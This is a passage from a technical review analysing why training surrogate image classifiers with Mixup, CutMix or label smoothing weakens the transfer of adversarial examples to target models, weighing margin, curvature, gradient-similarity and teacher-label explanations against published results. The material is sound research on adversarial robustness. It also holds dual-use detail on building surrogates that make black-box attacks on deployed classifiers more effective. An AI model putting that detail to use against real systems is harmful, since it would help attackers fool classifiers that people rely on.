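Oh and Yun also trained a VGG-19 and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each method and used PGD to estimate how large a perturbation each image needed to cross the decision boundary. The distances were generally largest with Mixup, smaller with CutMix and smallest with standard training. But CutMix has the worst transfer. If larger pixel margins caused the drop, Mixup should reduce transfer more than CutMix does.

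The linear theory doesn't predict these larger distances. On linearly separable data, standard training tends towards the boundary whose Euclidean distance to the nearest training point is as large as possible, so Mixup can't increase that distance. The effect on CIFAR-10 must come from something the linear model leaves out. It may also be partly a measurement artefact, since PGD gives only an upper bound on the true distance and overstates it whenever it misses a smaller perturbation that crosses the boundary.

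Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues found that Mixup and CutMix made CIFAR-10 networks easier to fool by perturbations of 1/255, which is in some tension with the previous result. The two results could both hold if mixing moves the boundary away from most images but leaves more images very close to it. The two studies also used different training settings.

Boundary thickness is a different measure, the width of the uncertain region around the decision boundary. *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (Yang, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the distance over which the difference between two class probabilities stays within a chosen range. The paper uses a range of 0 to 0.75, which with two classes means confidence from 50% to 87.5%. In the one-pixel example, that region is about 2 grey levels wide under standard training and 15 under Mixup.

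Mixup gave thicker decision boundaries than standard training across ResNets, VGGs and a DenseNet, with thickness measured on 320 CIFAR-10 images at a time along the line from each image to an adversarial version. Two models can have equal pixel margins and different thicknesses, so this change in the surrogate is separate from any change in its pixel margin. Because a Mixup surrogate's boundary is thicker, an attack has to go further past it before the surrogate becomes confident in the wrong class. At that point, the target may be confident, undecided or still correct.

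In *Pushing Boundaries*, Fisher, Meng and Papyan (2024) examined the last-layer features from which a network computes its logits. Under standard training, these features tend to form one tight cluster per class, with the clusters evenly spaced, a pattern called neural collapse. With Mixup, the features of mixtures of two images from the same class still gathered at that class's cluster. Those of mixtures from different classes formed narrow channels along the boundary between the two classes, with the most even mixtures in the middle. In a network trained without Mixup, the features of the same mixtures lay scattered between the clusters.

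The channels appeared in a wide ResNet and a vision transformer, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a dataset of clothing images. So a Mixup network organises its features around mixtures in a way that a standard network doesn't. An attack could plausibly push an image into one of these channels, which have no equivalent in a standard target. But distances between features don't correspond to distances between pixels, and Fisher and colleagues didn't trace adversarial examples through the features.

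### The argument, premise by premise

The explanation by margins needs three things to be true:

1. Mixing moves the surrogate's boundary.
2. Because of that move, the attack crosses the boundary at a different place or ends at a different depth beyond it.
3. The perturbed image is still on the correct side of the target's boundary.

The measurements of distance and thickness support the first premise on CIFAR-10, at least for Mixup. They give the distance to the boundary, but the explanation depends more on the boundary's orientation. The third premise only describes a failed transfer, and the transfer rate already measures how often that happens.

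The second premise, that the moved boundary changes the perturbations, is conjecture. Perturbations from mixed surrogates must differ from those of standard surrogates, because they fool the same targets less often, but none of these studies shows that the boundary causes the difference. Mixing also alters the curvature, the softness of the predictions and the features the network uses, and any of these could change the perturbations.

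Results at different perturbation budgets suggest that perturbations from mixed surrogates fail more because they point the wrong way than because they stop short of the target's boundary. If they only stopped short, a larger budget should carry most of them across. Yet on CIFAR-10, perturbations from heavy CutMix surrogates at 16/255 still transfer less than those from standard surrogates at 4/255. On ImageNette they transfer more, but over 80% still fail. Stopping short may play some part on CIFAR-10, where AutoAttack perturbations from the mixed surrogates transfer better than PGD perturbations at the same large budget.

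### Where several boundaries meet

Wang and Yin (2023), in *Rethinking Mixup for Improving the Adversarial Transferability*, propose that adversarial examples transfer best near a point where the boundaries of several other classes meet. They illustrate this with three classes in a plane and two accurate linear models whose boundaries differ slightly. An image of class I that has only just crossed into class II on one model may still be in class I on the other, while an image near the border between classes II and III is well outside class I on both.

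In the same illustration, adding other images during the attack, as Admix does, moved the perturbed point towards that border. Wang and Yin then built MIST, an attack that mixes in other images more strongly. With a standard ResNet-18 as the surrogate on ImageNet, mixing raised the success rate of a momentum attack from 68.2% to 93.5% against a ResNet-101, and from 22.1% to 42.1% against a vision transformer.

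These gains don't establish the hypothesis. MIST averages gradients over 30 mixed images at each step, and averaging alone can make a perturbation less specific to one surrogate. Wang and Yin tracked the path towards the meeting point only in the plane, so it is unclear whether the ImageNet examples end up near one. The experiments also mixed images only during the attack, on surrogates with standard training, so they don't directly test the effect of Mixup or CutMix in training.

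The hypothesis could be extended to surrogates trained with Mixup or CutMix, but its prediction for them is unclear. Each mixed label combines at most two classes, so training shapes the boundaries between pairs and provides no examples where three classes meet. If PGD leaves images in the region between two classes, the hypothesis predicts poor transfer. But softer predictions spread the gradient over several wrong classes, which could push images towards points where several classes meet and improve transfer.

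Wang and Yin's starting assumption fits the evidence less well. They suppose that the better two models perform, the more similar their decision boundaries are, and that this similarity is why adversarial examples transfer. Mixup and CutMix surrogates are more accurate than standard ones, but their adversarial examples transfer worse. Either their boundaries are less similar to the target's despite the higher accuracy, or similar boundaries aren't enough for transfer.

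### A measurement that would settle it

The missing evidence is the surrogate's and the target's margins along the same perturbation. For a clean image $x$ and its perturbed version $x'$, an experimenter would compute both models' logit margins at

$$x_t = x + t\,(x' - x)$$

for values of $t$ from 0 to perhaps 4, clipping pixels that leave the valid range. The perturbed image is at $t = 1$. Let $t_F$ and $t_G$ be the values at which the surrogate and the target first change class. Comparing mixed and standard surrogates on the same images would separate several possibilities:

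- If $t_G$ is typically just above 1 for the mixed surrogate, its perturbations point the right way but stop short. Their average size would show whether PGD had wasted part of the budget.
- If the target hasn't changed class even at $t = 4$, the perturbations cross the surrogate's boundary in a direction that the target doesn't share.
- If mixing changes $t_F$ on some images much more than on others, but transfer falls equally on all of them, the moved boundary is probably not the cause.

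Measuring the gap between the two highest wrong-class logits at $t = 1$ would also test Wang and Yin's hypothesis. If the gap is small, an image that has crossed the boundary lies near a meeting point, and such images should transfer more often. None of this requires new training if the existing surrogates and targets are available.

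## Lower gradient similarity to the target as a cause

A perturbation crafted on the surrogate fools the target only if the pixel changes that raise the surrogate's loss also raise the target's. If Mixup or CutMix turned the surrogate's input gradient away from the target's, the attack would use its perturbation budget on changes that hardly affect the target. Zhang, Hu and colleagues favour this explanation, together with curvature, and their measurements on standard targets fit it well. But when the target was itself trained with Mixup, the surrogate whose gradients are more similar to the target's transfers worse.

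### Measuring similarity

The gradient similarity of a surrogate $F$ and a target $G$ at an image is the cosine of the angle between their input gradients:

$$S = \frac{\nabla_x \ell_F \cdot \nabla_x \ell_G}{\|\nabla_x \ell_F\|\,\|\nabla_x \ell_G\|}$$

The cosine similarity between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

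Suppose the gradient at a two-pixel image is (0.03, 0.04) on the surrogate and (0.04, −0.02) on the target, in units of loss per grey level. Brightening the first pixel raises both losses, but brightening the second raises the surrogate's loss and lowers the target's. The gradients have a dot product of 0.0004 and lengths of 0.05 and 0.045, so their cosine similarity is 0.18. Moving the image a distance of 10 along the surrogate's gradient changes the pixels by 6 and 8. This raises the surrogate's loss by 0.5 but the target's by only 0.24 − 0.16 = 0.08. Moving the same distance along the target's own gradient would raise the target's loss by 0.45.

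Gradient similarities between real networks are also low. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 with standard training have an average cosine similarity of 0.141, an angle of about 82 degrees. This is still well above chance, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), and the cosine between two random directions in that many dimensions is typically within about 0.02 of zero. A perturbation can add up small gains across all these values, which is how a pair with a similarity of 0.141 can have a transfer rate of 71% at 8/255.

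### Why similarity should matter

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the role of the cosine by treating the target's loss as linear near the image. An attack that moves a distance $\epsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient then raises the target's loss by

$$\Delta \ell_G = \epsilon \, S \, \|\nabla_x \ell_G\|$$

An attacker with access to the target could follow the target's gradient and raise its loss by the full $\epsilon \|\nabla_x \ell_G\|$. The similarity is the share of that increase that remains when the attacker has to use a surrogate's gradient instead. In the two-pixel example, the surrogate's gradient raises the loss by 0.08 out of a possible 0.45, or 18%.

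The share of the possible gain that the attack achieves is a little different for PGD, which limits each pixel separately and uses only the signs of the gradient. With a budget of 8 grey levels, the surrogate's signs raise both pixels by 8, and the target's loss rises by 0.16. Raising the first pixel and lowering the second would be best against the target and would increase its loss by 0.48. The attack therefore achieves a third of the possible gain, although the cosine is 0.18. The cosine is a reasonable but inexact proxy for this share in the transfer experiments.

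Demontis and colleagues identify two other influences on transfer. One is the length of the target's gradient, which does not depend on the surrogate. The other is how much the surrogate's loss varies with the sample of data used to train it, because an attack on a highly variable loss may reach a maximum that exists only on that surrogate. In tests on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, they report that surrogates with better aligned gradients transferred better. Their neural networks for the digits had only two hidden layers of 50 units each, so the results are better evidence for the principle than for the size of the effect in a ResNet.

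The linear approximation breaks down when the gradient changes direction quickly as the image changes. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) proved in *TRS* that, for small perturbations, transfer between two accurate models is limited if the models have dissimilar gradients and low curvature. Dissimilar gradients alone do not guarantee limited transfer. For example, two finely zigzagging boundaries can follow the same overall course even though their segments are at right angles almost everywhere, and a perturbation that crosses one will usually cross the other.

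*TRS* trained ensembles of CIFAR-10 networks with a penalty on the gradient similarity between members. With only that penalty, an iterative attack with a budget of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 2.5/255) reduced the ensemble's accuracy to zero. Adding a penalty on the length of the gradients at the training images raised accuracy under attack to 17.1%, and penalising the longest gradients found near each image raised it to 50.6%. The attacker could compute the gradients of the whole ensemble, so this wasn't a transfer attack. But it is a rare case of researchers changing gradient similarity on purpose, and low similarity at the training images did not stop a single perturbation from fooling the members together.

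### The lower bound on transfer

Zhang, Hu and colleagues adapted a bound from *TRS* to show how similarity and curvature combine. Let $u$ and $v$ be vectors of length 1 along the surrogate's and the target's gradients, and let $\delta$ be a perturbation of length at most $\epsilon$. The proof runs as follows:

1. Any perturbation that fools the surrogate moves the image at least $c_F$ along $u$.
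2. The movement along $v$ can fall short of the movement along $u$ by at most $\epsilon\|u - v\|$. For two vectors of length 1, $\|u - v\| = \sqrt{2 - 2S}$.
3. The attack may fail on a share $\alpha$ of the images. On those, the movement along $v$ could be as bad as $-\epsilon$. This gives a minimum for the average movement along $v$ over all images.
4. A movement of at least $c_G$ along $v$ is certain to fool the target. Since no image can move further than $\epsilon$, a high average leaves room for only a limited share of images that fall short of $c_G$.

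Subtracting that share and the models' ordinary mistakes gives

$$P(\text{transfer}) \ge (1-\alpha) - (\gamma_F + \gamma_G) - \frac{\epsilon(1+\alpha) - c_F(1-\alpha)}{\epsilon - c_G} - \frac{\epsilon(1-\alpha)}{\epsilon - c_G}\sqrt{2 - 2\underline{S}}$$

This form combines the last two steps of the published proof. The bound for targeted attacks in *TRS* has the same structure, with the signs of $c_F$ and $c_G$ reversed, which supports including the $c_F$ term. Zhang, Hu and colleagues thank a reader for finding an error in their original proof, so the bound may differ between copies of the paper.

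As before, $1-\alpha$ is the guaranteed surrogate fooling rate, $\gamma_F$ and $\gamma_G$ are the clean error rates, and $c_F$ grows as the surrogate's curvature falls, which raises the bound. The target's counterpart, $c_G$, is larger when the target is harder to fool, which lowers the bound. $\underline{S}$ is the lowest gradient similarity on any image, and the square root shrinks to zero as $\underline{S}$ approaches 1.

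The bound gives no information at the similarities that real networks have. Suppose everything else favours the attacker, so that the attack always fools the surrogate, neither model makes mistakes on clean images, $c_F$ equals $\epsilon$ and $c_G$ is zero. The bound on the transfer rate is then $1 - \sqrt{2 - 2\underline{S}}$, which is positive only if $\underline{S}$ exceeds 0.5. At a similarity of 0.141, it is about −31%. The actual bound would be lower, because the formula requires the lowest similarity and 0.141 is an average. The highest average similarity between a ResNet-18 surrogate and a VGG-16 target in the study is 0.224, which gives about −25%.

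The second step loses most of the information. If a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ points exactly along the surrogate's gradient and the similarity is 0.141, it moves the image forward by 0.141$\epsilon$ along the target's gradient. The inequality guarantees only −0.31$\epsilon$, which would be a movement backwards. The bound is a sensible guide to which properties of a surrogate to measure, but the evidence that a fall in similarity from 0.141 causes the drop in transfer has to come from the experiments.

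### Training on a shifted distribution

Zhang, Hu and colleagues came to their hypothesis through adversarial training. They noticed that the larger the perturbations in a surrogate's training images, the less similar its gradients were to those of standard targets. They attributed this to a shift in the data. Let $D$ be the ordinary distribution of images and labels, and $D'$ a changed one. Their hypothesis is that if $D'$ is far enough from $D$, then on average

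$$S(F_{D'}, G_D) < S(F_D, G_D)$$

is likely to hold, so a surrogate trained on $D'$ aligns less well with a target trained on $D$ than a surrogate trained on $D$ does. Mixup and CutMix are clear examples of such a shift, since no ordinary photograph is a blend of a cat and a dog with a label of 0.7 and 0.3.

The hypothesis is hard to refute as stated because it gives no way to measure the distance between $D$ and $D'$. If a method leaves similarity unchanged, one could always say that it shifts $D$ too little. Cutout might be such a case, since it lowered similarity slightly on CIFAR-10 but had little effect on ImageNette.

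For Mixup and CutMix, however, the prediction holds on both datasets, and heavier mixing generally lowers gradient similarity further. The table gives average similarities on CIFAR-10 between ResNet-18 surrogates and VGG-16 targets.

| Surrogate's training | Standard target | Mixup target | CutMix target | Label-smoothing target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.141 | 0.038 | 0.056 | 0.014 |
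| Mixup | 0.035 | 0.160 | 0.026 | 0.011 |
| CutMix | 0.036 | 0.017 | 0.064 | 0.008 |
| Cutout | 0.103 | 0.042 | 0.055 | 0.013 |
| Label smoothing | 0.047 | 0.025 | 0.023 | 0.022 |

Mixup and CutMix each reduce the surrogate's gradient similarity to a standard target to about a quarter of its baseline. Under the linear approximation, a perturbation of a given length along the surrogate's gradient would then raise the target's loss by only about a quarter as much. This reduction is easily large enough to affect transfer, but the transfer rate need not fall proportionally, because the target's prediction changes only when the image crosses a decision boundary.

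The table also suggests that the two methods change gradients in different ways. A Mixup surrogate and a Mixup target have a gradient similarity of 0.160, slightly more than two standard networks. Mixup therefore turns gradients towards a direction that other Mixup networks share. Two CutMix networks reach only 0.064, so CutMix gradients seem to vary much more from network to network. Gradients from Mixup and CutMix networks are less similar to each other than to those from a standard network.

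Softer predictions can explain some of this turning, because they change how much weight each wrong class has in the gradient. A rough calculation suggests that they can't explain all of it. If ten classes have logit gradients that are equally long and orthogonal, a loss gradient that puts all its wrong-class weight on one class still has a cosine of 0.75 with one that spreads that weight evenly over all nine. If real networks behave similarly, a fall to a quarter means that mixing also changes how the logits respond to the pixels.

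Zhang, Hu and colleagues extended the hypothesis to attackers who don't know how the target was trained. They gave each surrogate a point for every kind of target to which it was more similar than the standard surrogate was, and subtracted a point for every kind to which it was less similar. Over six kinds of target, Mixup and CutMix each scored −4, because each was more similar only to targets trained the same way. The score doesn't reflect the size of each difference. For the Mixup surrogate, the gain of 0.122 on a Mixup target is larger than the loss of 0.106 on a standard target. If a little under half of the targets were trained with Mixup and the rest were standard, the Mixup and standard surrogates would have the same average similarity to them.

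### Correlations across the surrogates

Gradient similarity correlates with transfer more strongly than any other property that Zhang, Hu and colleagues measured. Across their surrogates, its correlation with the transfer rate ranges from 0.59 to 0.92 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.72 to 0.86 on ImageNette, depending on the target and the perturbation budget. It exceeds the correlation for curvature in 22 of 24 comparisons. Both exceptions are on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, the largest budget.

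On CIFAR-10, the correlation with gradient similarity weakens as the perturbation budget grows, while the correlation with curvature strengthens. Against DenseNet-121, for example, the similarity correlation falls from 0.88 at 4/255 to 0.59 at 16/255. The pattern is much weaker on ImageNette, where the similarity correlation for DenseNet-121 barely changes between budgets.

Linear regressions on similarity and curvature together explain 77% to 92% of the variation in transfer on CIFAR-10 and 69% to 85% on ImageNette. Including clean accuracy and the surrogate fooling rate adds only a few percentage points. Curvature contributes little at small perturbation budgets but a lot at large ones. Against VGG-16, adding curvature to similarity raises the explained variation from 85% to 92% at 4/255 and from 67% to 89% at 16/255.

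These correlations are strong, but they pool surrogates from every training method in the study, including adversarial training, gradient penalties and sharpness-aware minimization. Much of the correlation could come from differences between those methods and standard training, so the results don't establish that similarity explains the differences among surrogates trained with Mixup and CutMix, or the size of the drop they cause. The study has 15 surrogates for each mixing method, from five mixing rates and three random seeds. That is enough for a first separate analysis, but the published correlations don't include one.

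Mixup and CutMix surrogates have almost the same gradient similarity to a standard VGG-16 (0.035 and 0.036), but CutMix transfers to it considerably less at both mixing rates in the main results. Zhang, Hu and colleagues don't state the mixing rates behind the similarities, so the two surrogates may not be equally heavily mixed. The surrogate trained with a gradient penalty has a similarity of 0.139, practically the same as with standard training, but it fools the VGG-16 93% of the time at 8/255, compared with 71% for standard training. Its low curvature can account for that gain, so the result fits the explanation based on both curvature and similarity, but not one based on similarity alone.

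A high correlation between gradient similarity and transfer at small budgets also explains less than it seems to. When the perturbation is small, the two are nearly the same thing, because both describe how well the surrogate's attack direction works on the target. The correlations don't address the harder question of why mixing changes the gradient's direction.

### Targets with the same training

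The Mixup target is the most serious problem for this explanation. A Mixup surrogate's gradient similarity to it is 0.160, compared with 0.038 for a standard surrogate. Under the linear approximation, the Mixup surrogate's perturbations should therefore raise the target's loss about four times as much. Yet the standard surrogate's success rate against this target is 15 percentage points higher. Both surrogates attack the same target, so its gradient length and general vulnerability can't explain the result.

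The same reversal occurs with CutMix and label smoothing. With CutMix, the matching surrogate is slightly more similar to the target than the standard one (0.064 compared with 0.056) but transfers 25 points worse. With label smoothing, the similarities are 0.022 and 0.014, and the gap in transfer is 26 points. These differences in similarity are small and have no error bars, so the two surrogates may be about equally aligned with the target. Even then, similarity would not explain why the matching surrogate transfers so much worse.

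Swapping which model had the mixed training raises a further difficulty for this explanation. Gradient similarity is almost the same for a standard surrogate and a Mixup target (0.038) as for a Mixup surrogate and a standard target (0.035). But the standard surrogate fools the Mixup target 69% of the time, while the Mixup surrogate fools the standard target 28% to 49% of the time at 8/255, depending on the mixing rate. If the 69% figure is also for 8/255, as seems likely, low similarity goes with poor transfer when the surrogate had the mixed training but not when the target did. A Mixup target may need a smaller perturbation in the shared direction, which could explain part of this asymmetry but not the reversal on a single target.

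Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that Mixup surrogates are generally a poor choice because their gradients align badly with those of every kind of target but one. That is a good reason to avoid them when the target's training is unknown, but it doesn't explain why their attacks transfer less well than those from standard surrogates to the one target their gradients match most closely.

Curvature could explain the conflict for Mixup. Mixup mostly raised the surrogate's curvature on CIFAR-10, so the surrogate's gradient may match the target's at the clean image but diverge from it within the perturbation budget. The standard surrogate's gradient would match less well at the clean image but change direction more slowly. The analysis in *TRS* supports the general idea, since the link between gradient similarity and transfer weakens as curvature rises.

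But curvature can't explain why label smoothing reduces transfer, because label smoothing lowered the surrogate's curvature. Against a target trained with label smoothing, a surrogate also trained with label smoothing has lower curvature than the standard surrogate and at least as much gradient similarity to the target, yet it transfers 26 points worse. The two surrogates are nearly equal in accuracy. Something else must be reducing transfer, and it may well affect Mixup and CutMix too, since all three methods train on softened labels.

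The similarity measurements could also be misleading because they compare gradients at the clean image, which determine only the start of the attack. Computing the similarity at every step of PGD, for both surrogates against the same Mixup target, would test this directly. If the Mixup surrogate's advantage in similarity disappears after a few steps, the measurements at clean images were a poor guide. If it persists, gradient similarity doesn't determine which surrogate transfers better.

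Average similarity can also be a poor guide to transfer. If the similarity were 0.64 on a quarter of the images and zero on the rest, the average would be 0.16, but the attack might transfer only on that quarter. A surrogate with a similarity of 0.04 on every image could do better if that is usually enough for the attack to transfer. Comparing transfer rates on images with equal similarity would show whether this happens.

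It is also possible that the shared gradient of two Mixup networks points mostly towards lower confidence and less towards any particular wrong class, which can raise the loss without changing the prediction. If all the probability that the true class loses goes to one wrong class, the target's prediction changes once the true class falls below 50%, at a loss of 0.69. If that probability spreads evenly over nine wrong classes, the prediction doesn't change until the true class falls below 10%, at a loss of 2.3. However, the matching surrogate also does worse in targeted attacks, which push towards a single class, so this is unlikely to be the full explanation. The published similarities use the loss for the true class, while a proper test for targeted attacks would use the loss for the chosen class.

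Finally, PGD might fail on the Mixup surrogate itself, which would cap the transfer rate under the strict definition. Attack failure is more likely a small contributor than the main cause, because the surrogate fooling rate is generally high and AutoAttack yields only a small gain at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

### Recent work on gradients away from the clean image

Newer research on transfer attacks gives some indirect support to the idea that the gradient at a single point is a poor guide to transfer. In the 2026 benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, the plain iterative attack transferred worst of the gradient-based attacks. The paper attributes this to overfitting to the surrogate. The best attack samples points around the image, looking for a region where the loss is flat, and the second-best approximates the loss's second derivatives. Both use information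 about how the gradient changes around the image, which gradient similarity at the clean image leaves out. But these results come from changing the attack, so they don't show what Mixup and CutMix do to a surrogate's gradients.

*RaPA* (2025), which proposes an attack that randomly removes some of the surrogate's parameters, lists differences in training procedure, architecture and parameter settings among the factors that still limit transfer. This is compatible with the distribution-shift hypothesis but too general to test it. A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that measured gradient similarity for Mixup or CutMix surrogates, though it could easily have missed one. The available similarity figures for mixed surrogates come from a single study, and those for matching targets come from one pair of architectures on CIFAR-10.

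## Whether the mixed images or the mixed labels do the damage

Mixup and CutMix change both the training images and their labels, and the label changes seem to do more to reduce transfer. Softening the labels of unmixed images is enough to reduce transfer sharply, and a surrogate trained on CutMix images transfers better than a standard one if a previously trained network supplies the labels. Changing only the images can also reduce transfer, but mainly on CIFAR-10 and at strong settings.

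### Changing only the images or only the labels

Cutout blanks out a random region of the image and leaves the label unchanged, while label smoothing leaves the image unchanged and moves a fixed share of the label's weight from the true class to all the others equally. With a share of 0.1 and ten classes, every photograph of a cat gets a label of 0.9 for cat and about 0.011 for each of the other nine.

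Zhang, Hu and colleagues trained surrogates with both methods, and with Mixup and CutMix, at five strengths each. The table gives untargeted transfer rates, in per cent, to VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Surrogate's training | What changes | Mildest setting | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 71.4 | – |
| Cutout | Images | 71.9 | 53.1 |
| Label smoothing | Labels | 44.8 | 46.8 |
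| Mixup | Both | 49.1 | 27.6 |
| CutMix | Both | 37.6 | 15.7 |

At the mildest settings, Cutout makes no measurable difference, while label smoothing lowers transfer by 27 points, slightly more than light Mixup does and less than light CutMix does. The other three targets show the same contrast between Cutout and label smoothing. Averaged over all four targets, the transfer rate is 81.1% with standard training, 80.3% with mild Cutout and 50.4% with mild label smoothing.

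The mildest settings of these methods aren't directly comparable. Mild label smoothing takes 10% of the label away from the true class on every image. Light Mixup gives the image with the smaller weight in each mix only about 2.5% of the label, averaged over the training set. Mild Cutout masks a region of at most 8 by 8 pixels, or 6% of a CIFAR-10 image. Gentler label smoothing might do as little harm as mild Cutout, so the table can't show how much of light Mixup's drop comes from its labels.

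Image changes can also lower transfer at the strongest settings. Cutout with masks of up to 24 by 24 pixels, or 56% of the image, lowers transfer to VGG-16 by 18 points. In targeted attacks, strong Cutout lowers the four-target average from 46.1% to 20.7%, about the same as light Mixup does.

Softer labels alone also can't explain the drop in transfer under heavy Mixup on CIFAR-10. The strongest label smoothing moves half of each label's probability off the true class, far more than heavy Mixup does on average, yet adversarial examples from the label-smoothed surrogate transfer much better. Either the blended images add to the damage, or giving the lost probability to a single other class does more harm than spreading it evenly.

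On ImageNette, the mixed images seem to reduce transfer less than the mixed labels do. At 16/255, strong Cutout lowers the average transfer rate only from 59.1% to 54.5%, even though its masks can cover half the image. Label smoothing lowers it to 26.5% at the mildest setting and 19.0% at the strongest, close to the 16.6% of heavy CutMix. The ImageNette surrogates started from weights that already classified ImageNet well, so missing pixels may have affected them less.

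The result for Cutout is similar on full ImageNet. When Yang and colleagues masked a square covering a quarter of each training image, the average transfer rate over their nine targets fell from 60.4% to 58.4%, a much smaller drop than with ordinary Mixup or CutMix.

Cutout also reduces gradient similarity the least. Zhang, Hu and colleagues attribute such reductions to a shift in the training distribution, and they suggest that changing the labels affects the gradient's direction more than changing the images does.

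But Cutout and label smoothing only approximate the image and label halves of Mixup and CutMix. Cutout doesn't add a second object to the image, and label smoothing spreads weight over all the wrong classes instead of putting it on one. A direct test would train one surrogate on mixed images with the one-hot label of the larger component, and another on unmixed images with a label split between the true class and one random class. Neither study reports such surrogates.

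### CutMix images with teacher labels

Yang and colleagues provide the sharpest available test, because they kept the CutMix images and changed only the labels. They call their surrogate a dark surrogate model, after "dark knowledge", a name for the information in the probabilities that a trained network assigns to wrong classes. They train it as follows:

1. Take a network with standard training as the teacher and keep its weights fixed.
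2. Start the surrogate from random weights.
3. Make a CutMix image from two training images and discard the label that the area rule would give it.
4. Run the mixed image through the teacher and use the resulting class probabilities as the label.
5. Update the surrogate to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, then repeat from the third step.

With $T$ for the teacher's class probabilities and $f$ for the surrogate's, the loss on a mixed image $\tilde{x}$ is the cross-entropy between the two:

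$$L = -\sum_i T_i(\tilde{x}) \log f_i(\tilde{x})$$

Suppose a patch from a photograph of a papillon, a small dog, covers 30% of a photograph of a Persian cat. The area rule gives the label 0.7 Persian cat and 0.3 papillon, whatever the patch shows. If the patch contains only lawn, the teacher might give 0.95 to Persian cat, most of the rest to other cats and almost nothing to papillon. If the patch contains the dog's face and hides the cat's, the teacher might put most of the probability on papillon.

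The table gives average transfer rates over the nine ImageNet targets, in per cent, for ResNet-18 surrogates attacked in the same way at 16/255.

| Training images | Labels | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unmixed | One-hot | 60.4 |
| CutMix | Ordinary CutMix labels | 52.0 |
| CutMix | Teacher labels | 78.3 |

Changing the labels on CutMix images raises the average transfer rate by 26 points, with gains of between 18 and 31 points on each of the nine targets. Differences between training runs are unlikely to produce a gap this large. The surrogate with teacher labels also beats the standard one by 18 points, so training on CutMix images doesn't in itself make a poor surrogate.

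Teacher labels raised transfer on ImageNet even without mixing, but adding Cutout, Mixup or CutMix raised it further. It is therefore unlikely that the teacher's own benefit is hiding some harm from the mixed images. Mixing the images increases transfer when the labels come from a teacher, but reduces it with ordinary labels.

### Where the teacher's advantage comes from

On CIFAR-10, teacher labels barely improve transfer unless the images are also mixed. Across the six pairs of architectures that Yang and colleagues tested with a single-step attack, the average transfer rate was 58.7% with standard training, 59.2% with teacher labels on unmixed images and 81.5% with teacher labels on CutMix images. The teacher was not the target in any of these pairs.

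This is probably because the teacher's predictions on its own training images are so confident that its labels for them are practically one-hot. When Yang and colleagues gave a ResNet-18 teacher 50,000 CutMix images instead, its confidence was clearly lower on about 40% of them. The teacher's labels for the other images contain little information that a one-hot label lacks.

Under the area rule, the larger share of an ordinary CutMix label is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 across images. In the same measurement, the teacher puts almost all of the label on one class for roughly 60% of the CutMix images. Teacher labels are therefore often harder than ordinary CutMix labels, so their advantage can't come simply from being softer.

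Teacher labels can help without mixing when the teacher is less certain. Yang and colleagues also attacked face-verification models, which decide whether two photographs show the same person. They altered one photograph so that the target would no longer match it to another of the same person. Against ArcFace, the success rate was 77.4% with a standard surrogate, 84.2% with teacher labels and 90.3% with teacher labels and CutMix, so about half of the gain came from the teacher labels alone.

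### Changing the teacher

The choice of teacher makes a large difference to the transfer rate. The table gives average transfer rates over the nine ImageNet targets, in per cent. The last three columns are for surrogates trained on CutMix images with labels from the named teacher.

| Surrogate | Standard training | ResNet-18 teacher | DenseNet-121 teacher | MobileNetV2 teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
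| ResNet-18 | 60.4 | 78.3 | 71.9 | 81.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 60.0 | 90.2 | 79.6 | 87.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | 50.9 | 72.2 | 59.6 | 60.8 |

Training with any of the teachers improves on standard training by 9 to 30 points. DenseNet-121 is the least useful teacher for all three surrogates, including another DenseNet-121. Teachers that share the surrogate's architecture are sometimes better and sometimes worse than those that don't, and Yang and colleagues leave open what makes a good teacher.

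A good surrogate isn't necessarily a good teacher. With standard training, MobileNetV2 is the weakest surrogate of the three but the best teacher for a ResNet-18. The student's transfer rate is 81.6%, compared with 50.9% for MobileNetV2 itself.

### Similar classes or imitation

Yang and colleagues argue that teacher labels work because they carry information about similar classes. A photograph of a papillon, for example, shares features with other small dogs. A one-hot label omits this similarity, and so does a CutMix label, which covers only the two source classes. A surrogate that learns these shared features should capture more of what makes an image look like each class, so its perturbations should depend less on its own peculiarities.

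Yang and colleagues contrast their single-teacher training with earlier work that trained a surrogate on the averaged outputs of several teachers. That work aimed to reproduce the benefit of attacking several models at once, which can't explain a gain from a single teacher. It also mixed the teachers' outputs with one-hot labels. When Yang and colleagues tried this mixing with one teacher on ImageNet, transfer rose steadily as the one-hot share fell, and was highest with none.

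These results also fit another explanation, that the surrogate learns to match a network with standard training over a wider range of inputs. Ordinary CutMix labels train the surrogate to respond to patched images in a way that standard networks don't, and labels from a standard teacher remove that difference. Under this explanation, mixing helps because it trains the surrogate to match the teacher on inputs unlike ordinary photographs, and adversarial examples are also such inputs. On CIFAR-10, unmixed images reveal little about the teacher's behaviour because its predictions for nearly all of them are near-certain.

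Imitation can explain why transfer recovers from 52.0% to the standard surrogate's 60.4%, but it less easily explains the further rise to 78.3%. A ResNet-18 that copied its ResNet-18 teacher perfectly would have the same gradients and so the same transfer rate as the teacher, about 60%. The extra 18 points must come from something the student doesn't copy. Perhaps it learns the teacher's broad behaviour but misses the fine details peculiar to that one network. This is plausible, but Yang and colleagues didn't measure it.

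The argument from similar classes implies that teacher labels should help more on ImageNet, which has many more closely related classes than CIFAR-10. But with the single-step attack and a ResNet-18 surrogate, the dark surrogate gains about 18 points over the standard one on CIFAR-10 and only about 9 on the three ordinary ImageNet targets. This is weak evidence against the argument, because the targets and image sizes also differ.

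A simpler possibility is that the teacher corrects bad labels. The area rule gives 30% of the label to the dog even when the patch shows only grass, whereas the teacher doesn't. This would explain why ordinary CutMix labels do harm, but not why the corrected version should beat standard training, whose labels are already mostly right.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

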